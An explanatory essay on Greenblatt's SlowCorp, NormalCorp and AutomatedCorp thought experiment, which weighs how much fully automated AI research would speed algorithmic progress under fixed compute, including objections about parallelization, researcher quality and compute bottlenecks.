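# SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp: a thought experiment about automating AI research

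## The three companies and the argument

SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp are three imaginary companies in a thought experiment about automating AI research. All three have the same total computing power, but they differ in how many researchers they have, how good those researchers are and how long those researchers can think. The comparison bears on how much faster AI methods would improve if AI systems did all the work of AI researchers while the stock of chips stayed the same. Nobody can yet settle that question by observation.

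Ryan Greenblatt published the thought experiment in May 2025 as *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. An intuition pump is a thought experiment that draws out a judgment in an easy case so that readers can apply it to a harder one. The post appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on the discussion forum LessWrong. Greenblatt wrote most of it, with help from Eli Lifland, and the guesses in it are Greenblatt's. He sits on the board of Forethought, a research institute, which lists him as chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Lifland is a forecaster who, with four others, wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development from April 2025.

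AI systems improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods, which get more ability out of the same computing power. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to better methods. Greenblatt's question is about algorithmic progress, the improvement that comes from better methods alone, whereas overall AI progress also includes growth in computing power and data. Finding better methods takes labour, to think of ideas, write code and interpret results, and research compute, the computing power that runs the experiments. Automation would multiply the labour but leave research compute roughly unchanged, so the answer depends on how much the extra labour would speed up algorithmic progress without more research compute. If the speedup is large, AI progress could feed on itself, because better methods would make the AIs doing the research more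 capable. Forecasters call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it accelerates.

### Three workforces and one computing budget

The table gives the companies as *Slow corporations* describes them, with a last row that follows by division.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands for | NormalCorp with slower, fewer and less able staff | A future leading AI company | A future company with fully automated AI research |
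| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading AI company that expanded fast | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |
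| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that AI companies used widely in 2024, and an H100-year is the amount of computing one H100 does in a year. Ten million chips for one year and 200,000 chips for 50 years both come to 10 million H100-years. SlowCorp's 500 million chips do about 9.6 million H100-years in a week, which Greenblatt rounds up to 10 million.

SlowCorp's chip count is unrealistic if taken literally. Romeo Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected that the whole world would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027. The companies' chip counts differ so that total computing stays constant while thinking time varies. It may be easier to picture each company running 10 million chips for one calendar year, with staff who think at different speeds. Dean expected the leading AI company to have about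 that many chips in mid-2027. Over the year, SlowCorp's staff would get only a week's worth of thinking done, while AutomatedCorp's would do 50 years of work.

Greenblatt varies two kinds of labour separately. Serial time is how long researchers have for steps that must follow one another. Parallel labour is the number of researchers working at the same time. A company can't freely swap one for the other, because if the design of an experiment depends on the result of the last one, the company has to wait for that result no matter how many researchers it has.

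Greenblatt also varies the quality of the staff. NormalCorp's 4,000 employees are the best it could find during a few years of aggressive hiring, around a core of about 300 people with longer experience in AI. He supposes that perhaps a fifth of the thousand best people on earth work there, but that most of the staff resemble typical tech employees. Everyone at SlowCorp is at the median level of a leading AI company. Greenblatt expects SlowCorp to lose more from having no stars than it gains from having no below-median staff.

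SlowCorp gets about 15 researcher-years of work, NormalCorp gets 4,000 and AutomatedCorp gets 10 million.

### From a slowdown to a speedup

Greenblatt starts with the downgrade from NormalCorp to SlowCorp. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match the algorithmic progress that SlowCorp makes in its week. By then NormalCorp has used a tenth of its computing budget, while SlowCorp has used all of its own. The guess therefore implies that SlowCorp, because it lacks people and time, gets no more out of its chips than NormalCorp gets out of a tenth as much computing.

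Greenblatt presents the figure as an intuition, without a calculation to support it. One reason to find it plausible is that 800 people with 625,000 chips each could launch an enormous number of experiments on the first day, but would have time to understand very few of the results and hardly any time to design new experiments based on them.

Moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp multiplies serial time by 50 and the workforce by 5, and it adds the above-median researchers. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies both serial time and the workforce by 50, and it raises every researcher to the level of the best. The second move is nominally larger. Greenblatt deliberately made its increase in headcount bigger to allow for the friction of large teams. He reasons that if the first move multiplies progress by ten or more, the second should do at least about as much, unless there is something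 special about the amount of labour AI companies have now. That gives AutomatedCorp a speedup of at least roughly 10x. His best guess is around 20x, though he doesn't derive that number either.

A speedup, in this sense, is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes than it would at NormalCorp. At 20x, a month at AutomatedCorp brings as much algorithmic progress as 20 months at NormalCorp would have brought from the same starting point. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that multiplying human progress by such a factor works because both workforces face the same stage of diminishing returns. A speedup doesn't imply that the faster pace will last. *AI 2027* illustrates this with a case in which the cost of training a model of a given ability has been halving every year. A 100x speedup would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five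 or ten times in all before researchers reached limits they would otherwise have met years later.

The argument is conditional, since Greenblatt asks readers to estimate SlowCorp's slowdown themselves and keep their view of automation consistent with that estimate. He doesn't claim to have shown that SlowCorp would be ten times worse. Somebody who thinks that progress depends mostly on experiments, and that SlowCorp would therefore make nearly as much progress as NormalCorp, should expect AutomatedCorp to gain little. Greenblatt and Lifland accept this at the outset. But some people believe both that a downgrade to SlowCorp would be crippling and that 200,000 tireless, first-rate AI researchers would barely change the pace. They need to explain why losing labour would matter so much more than gaining it. Some explanations exist, including the claim that computing power is the true limit.

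The two readings need slightly different premises. Inferring a speedup of at least 10x from a tenfold slowdown requires only that the upgrade have at least as large an effect as the downgrade. Inferring a small speedup from a small slowdown requires the stronger assumption that the two effects are about the same size. A sceptic who expects SlowCorp to do well can't rule out a large speedup from the weaker premise alone, although the sceptic's reason for that expectation (that labour contributes little compared with computing) may be enough to rule it out directly.

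### What AutomatedCorp stands for

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI systems match the best human researchers. It runs 200,000 copies at once, each 50 times as fast as a person, so they do 50 years of research in one calendar year. Greenblatt says the figures are basically those of *AI 2027* and that his own estimate is similar.

The match is close but not exact. In the scenario's September 2027, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of a system that surpasses every human at AI research, at about 50 times human thinking speed. The figure of 200,000 appears in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025). They estimate that a company with about 10 million H100-equivalents could run 200,000 superhuman AI researchers on 5% of its computing power. They use that term for a system that equals the most capable person in the field, works faster, and costs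 little enough for a company to run many copies.

The factor of 50 covers more than raw thinking speed. Greenblatt estimates that a factor of three comes from working around the clock. Part of the remaining factor of about 17 comes from better coordination and from sharing work with weaker models that do some tasks faster. He also accepts that the first AI systems able to do the whole job might be slower, fewer in number and expensive to run. In that case, AutomatedCorp describes the situation some time later, once costs have dropped. He doesn't think the delay changes the conclusion much.

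The argument also does not depend on when full automation arrives. In *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project moved its model's forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it had come to expect smaller speedups before full automation, but AutomatedCorp concerns what happens afterward.

*Takeoff Forecast* puts the speedup from superhuman AI researchers at 25x, compared with Greenblatt's 20x. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached this estimate without appealing to symmetry. They tried three methods. Multiplying a list of separate gains gave 417x, which they set aside because it felt too high. Combining survey answers about faster and better researchers with their own guesses about how much greater numbers would help and lost diversity would hurt gave 26x. The third method drew on an earlier report, in which five current or former employees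 of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the speedup in overall progress ranged from about 1.5x to 20x and averaged around 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert it to algorithmic progress, multiplied it by about 2.5 because every AI researcher would be as good as the company's best, and got 24x.

This agrees well with Greenblatt, but the support is weaker than it looks because Lifland worked on both documents, the surveys were tiny, and the adjustments are guesses. The spread of the five answers is perhaps more informative than their average, since people with inside experience disagreed by a factor of more than ten on nearly the same hypothetical.

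### What readers should set aside

Greenblatt adds several clarifications because the table has some implications he doesn't intend. The most distracting one concerns long computations. In its 50 years, AutomatedCorp could apparently spend five training one model on 50,000 chips. The real company behind the analogy has only one calendar year, so it would have to do the same computation on 2.5 million chips in about five weeks, which works only if the task splits up well enough. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore any such advantage for AutomatedCorp, as well as the trouble SlowCorp would have spreading its work over 500 million chips. In a tidier version, from a reply in the discussion under *Slow corporations*, every company has 10 million chips, but SlowCorp's are 50 times faster than normal and AutomatedCorp's are 50 times slower. The reader who had raised the problem agreed in principle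 but admitted to being unable to switch those intuitions off, which is a real weakness in a thought experiment that relies on intuition.

Greenblatt also assumes that running the AI researchers takes up 20% of the company's computing power. That is 2 million of its 10 million chips, or ten for each of the 200,000 fast copies, which works out at 0.2 chips for each researcher's worth of work at human speed. The table doesn't deduct this share, so AutomatedCorp has the same 10 million H100-years as the others, when only 8 million would be left for experiments and everything else. This overstates AutomatedCorp's resources, but a 20% cut in computing power is a minor correction to a claimed speedup of 10x or more. *Takeoff Forecast* and *Compute Forecast* both assume a smaller share, 5% or 6%.

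If AI systems need this little compute to run, methods must already have improved a great deal by the time the comparison begins, so experiments need less compute too. Greenblatt imagines that 100 H100s could train a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in a week. That is about 1/400 of the compute that *AI 2027* gives for the original GPT-4. NormalCorp has to start with the same improved methods, or part of AutomatedCorp's lead would come from those methods rather than from its labour.

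Finally, Greenblatt assumes that the company has made its AI researchers' ideas diverse enough. Otherwise, 200,000 copies of one system might do worse than a human team of the same size, even if each copy equaled the best human researcher, because the copies would tend to miss the same good ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not make this assumption. The calculation that gave them 26x includes an allowance for lack of diversity, which cuts the result by about half.

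## Whether slowing down and speeding up are comparable

Greenblatt's inference works only if the step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp matters at least as much as the step down to SlowCorp. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) later reasoned in the same way in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, arguing that automation could bring substantial speedups and that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. The group includes the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Their support isn't fully independent, because they thank Greenblatt for feedback. Unlike Greenblatt, they don't use the comparison to estimate the size of a speedup. They also list duplicated effort among the reasons why extra researchers might help less and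 less.

### The number of workers

Doubling a team rarely doubles its output, because people duplicate work, wait for one another and spend time coordinating. A parallelization exponent, p, is a simple way to express this. Multiplying the number of workers by N is equivalent to making the original workers N^p times as fast. If p is 1, ten times the staff would be as good as the original staff working ten times as fast, and if p is 0, the extra staff would add nothing.

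The penalty probably grows with the size of the team, which is why Greenblatt made the upward step in headcount 50x and the downward step only 5x. *Slow corporations* gives the equivalent exponents, 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger one:

5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Each change in headcount is then equivalent to a slightly more than threefold change in speed. Serial time adds another factor of 50 in each direction. Leaving quality aside, SlowCorp has about 154 times less labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times more.

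Other exponents give different ratios, which follow from the same formula:

| Assumption about headcount | SlowCorp's labour, relative to NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp's labour, relative to NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's: 0.7 below 4,000 people, 0.3 above | 154 times less | 160 times more |
| 0.4 throughout | 95 times less | 240 times more |
| 0.7 throughout | 154 times less | 770 times more |
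| 0.7 below 4,000 people, no gain at all above | 154 times less | 50 times more |

One commenter on the post thought the penalties would be worse than Greenblatt allows. A thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and the difficulty of managing them might grow faster than their number. The commenter accepted the model in general but considered a 10x speedup more likely than 20x. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also more capable and 50 times faster. He said that even at an exponent of 0.4, around the harshest he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to about a 5x gain in speed, on top of the 50x they already have.

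That reply seems right, though limited. Most of the labour gap comes from time, so adjusting for headcount can't change the total very much. Suppose that progress rises with a fixed power of labour and that a 154-fold loss of labour slows it tenfold. If every worker beyond the first 4,000 were useless, AutomatedCorp's remaining 50-fold advantage would still speed progress up about sixfold, which is well short of Greenblatt's 20x but still large.

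A deeper problem is that the exponent is constant. At p = 0.3, each doubling of staff increases speed by 23%, however large the staff already is. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that no number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. In his view, only a limited number of researchers can work usefully at once, and this limit rises as people develop better ways to divide and recombine the work. Nobody knows whether 200,000 AI researchers would exceed it. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than humans, since new copies can start with identical knowledge and read each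 other's experiment logs. But he considers today's copies far less diverse than a human team of equal size, a difficulty that Greenblatt assumes does not arise.

Current AI agents do duplicate work even when they can read each other's notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents worked on libexpat, a software library for reading XML files. Two of them independently chose the same next feature. One then posted a note claiming that line of work so that the others would avoid it, but the same two agents went on to duplicate a second feature. This all happened within 13 minutes, and the second version of each feature did not improve the best score. This is a single anecdote about four agents, and better management might have prevented the duplication. The paper's remedy is an advisor that explicitly assigns the work.

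### A week, a year and fifty years

Greenblatt's answer on headcount relies mostly on serial time, so it matters whether 50 times as much time helps AutomatedCorp over NormalCorp as much as it helps NormalCorp over SlowCorp. A week is an unnaturally short period for research. People have to read the relevant code, set up experiments and remember where they left off, so they may get far more than 50 times as much done in a year as in a week. In that case, getting started takes up much of SlowCorp's week but little of NormalCorp's year, so AutomatedCorp has less to gain from reducing that share further.

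Greenblatt suggests ignoring these disadvantages or giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total computing, which would cut its labour deficit from 154-fold to about 77-fold. Readers could also ask how long SlowCorp's staff would need to catch up with NormalCorp. He says a similar effect might favour AutomatedCorp, because 50 uninterrupted years could be worth more than 50 times as much as one year. But he concedes that the effect is probably stronger when going from a year to a week, given how people work in practice.

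The objection is weaker if SlowCorp's staff work through a calendar year but think 50 times more slowly. They would have joined the company long before and would bring half-finished projects into the year, as NormalCorp's staff do. They would still lack thinking time, but they wouldn't have to start from nothing and stop a week later.

Another commenter doubted that extra thinking time is worth much. They preferred to picture automation as more people who can think for longer between experiments, and tentatively expected the returns to that thinking to diminish quickly. They also thought it would be hard to pool the judgement of many researchers, because researchers acquire judgement mostly by running experiments. AutomatedCorp could do far more thinking than NormalCorp, but it would have no more compute for experiments. On this view, SlowCorp could still be crippled if the first few hours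 of thought about a result are worth a great deal and the next few hundred very little.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested something close to this on AI systems, using a benchmark of eight AI research tasks. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on one H100 for up to 40 hours. The first model can normally sit idle while an experiment runs, but in one variant they made Anthropic's Opus 5.0 keep working until it had produced 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. Opus became 1.38 times as efficient in using computing power. It also began to predict numerical results, set conditions for stopping an experiment early and search the literature more widely.

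The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. But the model also did better at higher reasoning-effort settings, which suggests that thinking can replace some experiments. The gain was modest for a 53% increase in total cost. The tasks were also small and gave quick feedback, so the results don't show what 50 times as much thinking would do at a company training the largest models.

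*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) also provides some evidence that running time alone stops helping. It reports that progress levels off under a fixed budget, both when one research agent runs for longer and when several run in parallel. A team of four communicating agents with forgetting built in beat strong parallel baselines by 10% on average. The levelling-off is a reason not to count extra time at its full value, although the improvement suggests that some of the limit comes from how the agents work.

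### The best researchers and the median

The two steps also differ because SlowCorp loses its best researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp only gains more of them. If a handful of outstanding people produce most of the progress, losing them would slow research severely, but most of AutomatedCorp's 200,000 might add little.

Greenblatt accepts that this could be a real asymmetry and describes a version that removes it. In that version, every researcher at SlowCorp would be worse by the gap between the median researcher and the best few, and every researcher at AutomatedCorp would be better by the same gap, which would put its best researchers far beyond human ability. He decided against this version because people find it hard to judge abilities outside the human range. He also expects early automation to produce many researchers at the level of the best humans, rather than a human-like spread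 with a few superhuman ones at the top.

The available numbers on quality come from a survey in *Takeoff Forecast*. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4x before seeing the answers. For research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, the median was 3.25x.

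The 6.25x compares two imaginary companies, one with all-median staff and one with all-best staff. A real company lies somewhere between them, so improving its staff would gain less than 6.25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it lies halfway in multiplicative terms, so that going from all-median to real staff gives 2.5x and going from real to all-best staff gives another 2.5x. The survey didn't ask where a real company lies, so they are assuming the symmetry that the objection disputes. If a real company's existing stars already make it five times as fast as an all-median company, raising everyone else to their level speeds it up by only 1.25x, the bottom of Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 90% range.

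The difference could greatly reduce AutomatedCorp's speedup. Suppose SlowCorp's tenfold slowdown is the product of 2.5x from quality and 4x from everything else. If quality has an equal effect in both directions, AutomatedCorp gets a tenfold speedup. But if quality accounts for 5x of the slowdown and only 1.25x of the speedup, with everything else contributing 2x to each, AutomatedCorp speeds up by only 2.5x. The second case is extreme, because it implies that losing more than 99% of the labour would only halve the pace. Still, it shows that the quality objection can weaken the argument more than the headcount objection can, and eight answers from friends aren't enough to dismiss it.

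### A company with time to adapt

Even if the quantities matched, SlowCorp might be the wrong comparison. A commenter asked what its researchers would do with 625,000 chips each. AI companies have developed their methods for a particular ratio of labour to computing power, and they can't change those methods quickly. A normal training run for a leading model takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one in its week.

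The commenter imagined that a SlowCorp that had always had scarce labour would spread training over many more chips and finish in a day, and that it would have automated much of the work of tuning models and studying how results change with scale. It might also have been a year or two ahead of real companies in developing models that use extra computing while answering. The commenter still expected this company to be slower than a present-day one, but drastically faster than a SlowCorp dropped into today's world, which would "mostly" flounder.

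SlowCorp's slowdown therefore has two parts. One comes from having less labour, and AutomatedCorp should get the opposite effect. The other comes from SlowCorp using methods that don't suit its situation, and AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit. If anything, AutomatedCorp has the same problem, though it also has plenty of time to solve it. Only the first part can support an estimate of the speedup, and the commenter tried to picture the adapted company but had no idea how fast it would be. This doesn't make a small speedup more likely than a large one, but it removes much of the thought experiment's appeal, which was that SlowCorp seemed easy to judge.

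Elapsed time may also affect the comparison. A commenter in the same discussion proposed "SlowCorp v2", which has the same 800 median researchers and 10 million H100-years as SlowCorp but spreads both over 50 years. It has 200,000 chips, and each researcher works one four-hour session a year, for a total of 200 hours, close to the 168 hours in SlowCorp's week. The commenter expected v2 to get a lot more done than the original, but still much less than AutomatedCorp.

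The two versions have almost the same labour, so labour can't explain the commenter's different expectations, which the commenter attributed to data transfer. Ten times as many chips generally won't finish a training run ten times sooner, because the chips have to wait for data. A related advantage of v2 is that its staff return each year to finished experiments and can learn from them 50 times. Jaffe and Sherburn note more generally that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, whereas a bigger cluster only allows more experiments per round. Greenblatt rules such effects out, so anyone whose estimate of SlowCorp's slowdown includes them must remove them before applying the estimate to AutomatedCorp.

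### The slow aliens

Greenblatt's most general defence of symmetry is a second thought experiment. In it, aliens have about as much computing power as humans but think 50 times more slowly, and their AI researchers are only as good as the median researcher at a leading human company. The aliens can ask what automating their research would do, and for them the upgrade would be much like the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

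An alien sceptic might say that faster and better researchers would hardly help, because the existing ones already get nearly everything they can out of the chips. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far behind NormalCorp must conclude that the alien is wrong. A human sceptic who makes the same claim about AutomatedCorp then needs a reason why it is true of humans when it was false of the aliens. Without one, Greenblatt argues, people should treat themselves as if they might be the slow aliens and expect roughly the same multiplier from both steps.

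Imagining aliens also helps with the adaptation objection. They have always had slow researchers, so their methods suit their circumstances, and both upgrades being compared now bring faster researchers into a field that slower ones built. But most readers probably imagined SlowCorp without such adaptation, and the tenfold guess was about that SlowCorp, so they would have to estimate the first step again.

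The argument does establish that the outside view, meaning reasoning from how things generally go in similar cases, doesn't show that the present human level of research ability is special. The claim that returns to effort always diminish is as true for the aliens as for humans, and it gives neither group reason to think the sharp drop comes just above its own level. But the argument applies better to speed and quality than to headcount, because the aliens differ from humans in how fast and how able they are, and Greenblatt himself assumes lower returns to adding people above 4,000 than below.

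The argument also cannot rule out that humans happen to be near the point where more thought stops helping. Returns to thought must run out eventually, for instance once researchers have done all the useful theory and know in advance which experiments are best to run. Greenblatt sees no particular reason to think that humans are close to this point, but he accepts that direct evidence could show that they are. He doubts that anyone can get such evidence just by reasoning about how AI research works, and puts more trust in experiments that vary the amount of labour.

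Some researchers have proposed experiments of roughly this kind. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, among other tests. Trammell would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. If experiments like these found that returns to labour collapse when labour rises just above its present level, humans would know something about their own position that the aliens' argument does not settle, and would have good reason to expect much less from AutomatedCorp than SlowCorp's troubles suggest.

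## Whether computing power would cap the speedup

AutomatedCorp gets 2,500 times as many researcher-years as NormalCorp but no more computing power. Many sceptics think the argument fails here, because researchers usually have to test a new method to learn whether it works, and the company has a limited number of chips for running tests. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* rejects a sudden software-driven acceleration mostly because of limits on experimental compute and real-world data. On this view, extra researchers could plan experiments better, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow, because new ideas get harder to find and take more experiments.

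*Slow corporations* illustrates the objection with wheat, which needs both land and water. With a hundredth of the water, a farmer would harvest far less from the same land, but 100 times more water would hardly help. An AI company that gains as much from an extra dollar spent on salaries as from one spent on chips may be like a farm with about the right amount of water. In that case, SlowCorp's losses would be poor evidence of how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

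### How well labour replaces chips

Economists model such cases with a CES production function, a formula for output from two inputs (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution). Tom Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is research compute and L is research labour, each relative to its present level. The weight α measures how much compute matters compared with labour at the starting point, and Davidson sets it at 0.5. ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). If ρ is 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α) and there is no ceiling.

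Neither Davidson nor Greenblatt put the three companies into this formula, but the calculation is short. With compute unchanged, α at 0.5 and the earlier labour ratios, which leave quality aside (154 times less for SlowCorp, 160 times more for AutomatedCorp), the results are:

| ρ | Ceiling on the speedup | SlowCorp's slowdown | AutomatedCorp's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 12x | 13x |
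| −0.2 | 32x | 23x | 7x |
| −0.4 | About 6x | 37x | 4x |

The slowdown and the speedup match only when ρ is close to 0. A lower ρ makes SlowCorp slower and AutomatedCorp's speedup smaller, so somebody can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be severely slowed and that full automation would only quadruple the pace. Greenblatt's guess of a slowdown of at least tenfold fits every row of the table, so it doesn't help choose between them. Better researchers wouldn't overcome the limit from computing power either. If their quality made AutomatedCorp's labour worth another 2.5 times as much, the three speedups would be 20x, 8.6x and 4.5x.

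The value of −0.4 comes from an Epoch AI post that Davidson quotes. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy, where inputs often limit one another, and cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for American manufacturing as an example. It argued that this degree of dependence would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI got the tenfold figure, and the 6x ceiling is his attempt to reconstruct the argument. He had heard of other economic estimates between −1.2 and −0.15, which give ceilings from about 2x to 100x.

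Davidson thinks these figures are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. For a doubling of labour, the formula gives 41% faster progress at ρ = 0 and 38% at ρ = −0.4, so such data can hardly distinguish the two values. At 160 times the labour, however, the results differ by a factor of three. The estimates also concern extra workers, whereas AutomatedCorp's main advantage is faster ones. Longer-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to 0. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's suggestion that businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs, and adds that fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

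He also estimates the ceiling directly by considering, partly in conversation with AI researchers, what a company could do with unlimited labour, such as design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early. He finds a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. In the table, that range gives AutomatedCorp a speedup of 7x to 13x. But the formula derives this speedup from his intuition about what abundant labour can do, so it is not independent evidence that abundant labour would produce a large speedup.

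### Bob and the abacus

Greenblatt answered Davidson in an online discussion in April 2025, and the SlowCorp comparison grew out of that exchange. He argued that the formula gives absurd results from other starting points. In one example, the world has today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Bob could assume the same ρ and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about fourfold, although real companies are clearly far more than four times as fast as Bob. In another example, today's researchers have only a man with an abacus to do their computing, and they could conclude that modern chips would barely help.

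Davidson replied that the argument for a low ceiling works only if neither input is already a hard limit, which is why he set α at 0.5. In Bob's world, nobody would pay for more chips, because Bob can't use the ones he has. Real companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and researchers also ask for more compute, so both inputs must be valuable.

This is a correct defence of the formula. Bob should put nearly all the weight on labour, which would make his ceiling enormous. But it also means the ceiling depends heavily on α. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is about 20x if α is 0.3 and less than 4x if α is 0.6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result that α should equal compute's share of research spending if companies spend their money where it brings the most progress. The news site The Information reported that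 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives an α of about 0.6. A participant in a later discussion guessed that Anthropic would gain 1.5x from doubling its researchers and 1.18x from doubling its chips, which implies an α of about 0.3.

Greenblatt's historical argument is harder to answer. Compute for AI experiments has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom. He estimates that the number of people working on frontier AI has grown by three or four orders of magnitude. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, such uneven growth should have meant that adding more of one was nearly useless at some point. Suppose that ρ is −0.4, that the two matter equally today, and that compute has grown by eight orders of magnitude and labour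 by four. The formula then implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 2%, which is hard to believe. Greenblatt added that if ρ were low, companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, which doesn't seem to be happening.

Davidson found the argument from lopsided growth against the simple formula "pretty compelling". It made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2 if compute itself is the second input.

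### Experiments near the frontier

This does not rule out another version of the objection. Davidson suggested that the scarce input may be near-frontier experiments, which use perhaps 1% as much compute as the largest training run. If a company has total compute C_t and its largest run uses C_f, it can run E = 100 × C_t / C_f of them. Davidson guesses that E has fallen slightly over the past decade, because the largest runs have grown at least as fast as companies' total compute. He estimates that labour has grown about a hundredfold, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and declining average quality. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold change would make experiments scarcer without making labour useless. This version also explains why companies keep spending so much on chips, since they need more compute every year just to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

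By Greenblatt's own figures, computing power could limit the speedup tightly. At the chip speed he assumes, 10 million H100-years is about 3 × 10^29 operations, and he imagines that training the AI researchers took about 10^28. A company that used its chips for nothing else could run about 3,000 experiments, each using 1% as many operations as that training run. SlowCorp would have nearly four experiments per employee in its week, NormalCorp fewer than one per employee in its year, and AutomatedCorp one for every 3,400 researcher-years.

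Smaller experiments would be far more plentiful. If training a model about as capable as GPT-4 takes as little compute as Greenblatt assumes, each company has enough to train more than five million of them. Whether computing power would cap the speedup therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments well below the frontier.

Davidson raised the near-frontier view in his original note but argued against it, pointing out that near-frontier experiments had become rarer over ten years without algorithmic progress slowing down. But the growing workforce may have made up for the loss, and he gave the view more credit in his exchanges with Greenblatt. Under *Slow corporations*, he objected that the seven-orders-of-magnitude figure addressed only the simple version of the bottleneck argument. He thought that if companies had gained all that compute but could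 never run an experiment larger than AlexNet, the extra compute might well have stopped helping, because there wouldn't have been enough people to plan so many experiments. Greenblatt wasn't sure, since the companies could have searched automatically through a huge number of designs.

Greenblatt also found it somewhat implausible that results from much smaller experiments would fail to carry over to larger ones. Davidson asked whether researchers could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Models that small may be unable to learn such skills, and researchers would then learn nothing about them from even a huge number of experiments. Models at the level of GPT-4 that need little computing power would solve this problem for the skills Davidson named, but it could return for abilities that only much larger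 models can learn.

Another participant said that many published ideas had worked at small scale and then failed, or even done harm, at larger scale, and quoted an interview in which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas described the same problem. The participant guessed that companies usually test new training methods at a hundredth of the final scale or more, but said they had no inside knowledge. Greenblatt replied that if a strong form of this claim were true, all past algorithmic progress would be irrelevant to larger future systems, yet companies still use old inventions such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models.

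Research on past advances gives the sceptics some support. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Both findings describe human research while compute was growing quickly, so they don't show how much a vastly larger workforce could learn from small experiments.

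A company might also avoid the limit by using less compute for its final training run. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could plan for a run of about 10^25 operations, roughly a thousandth of what it could otherwise use. It could then run 1,000 times as many experiments near that scale. He equated the lost compute with a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal pace. The company would make up the loss in under three months at a 20x speedup, but would need about a year at 4x. Davidson thought the strategy plausible. It would work less well if methods improve more slowly at small scale, as the pretraining estimate suggests.

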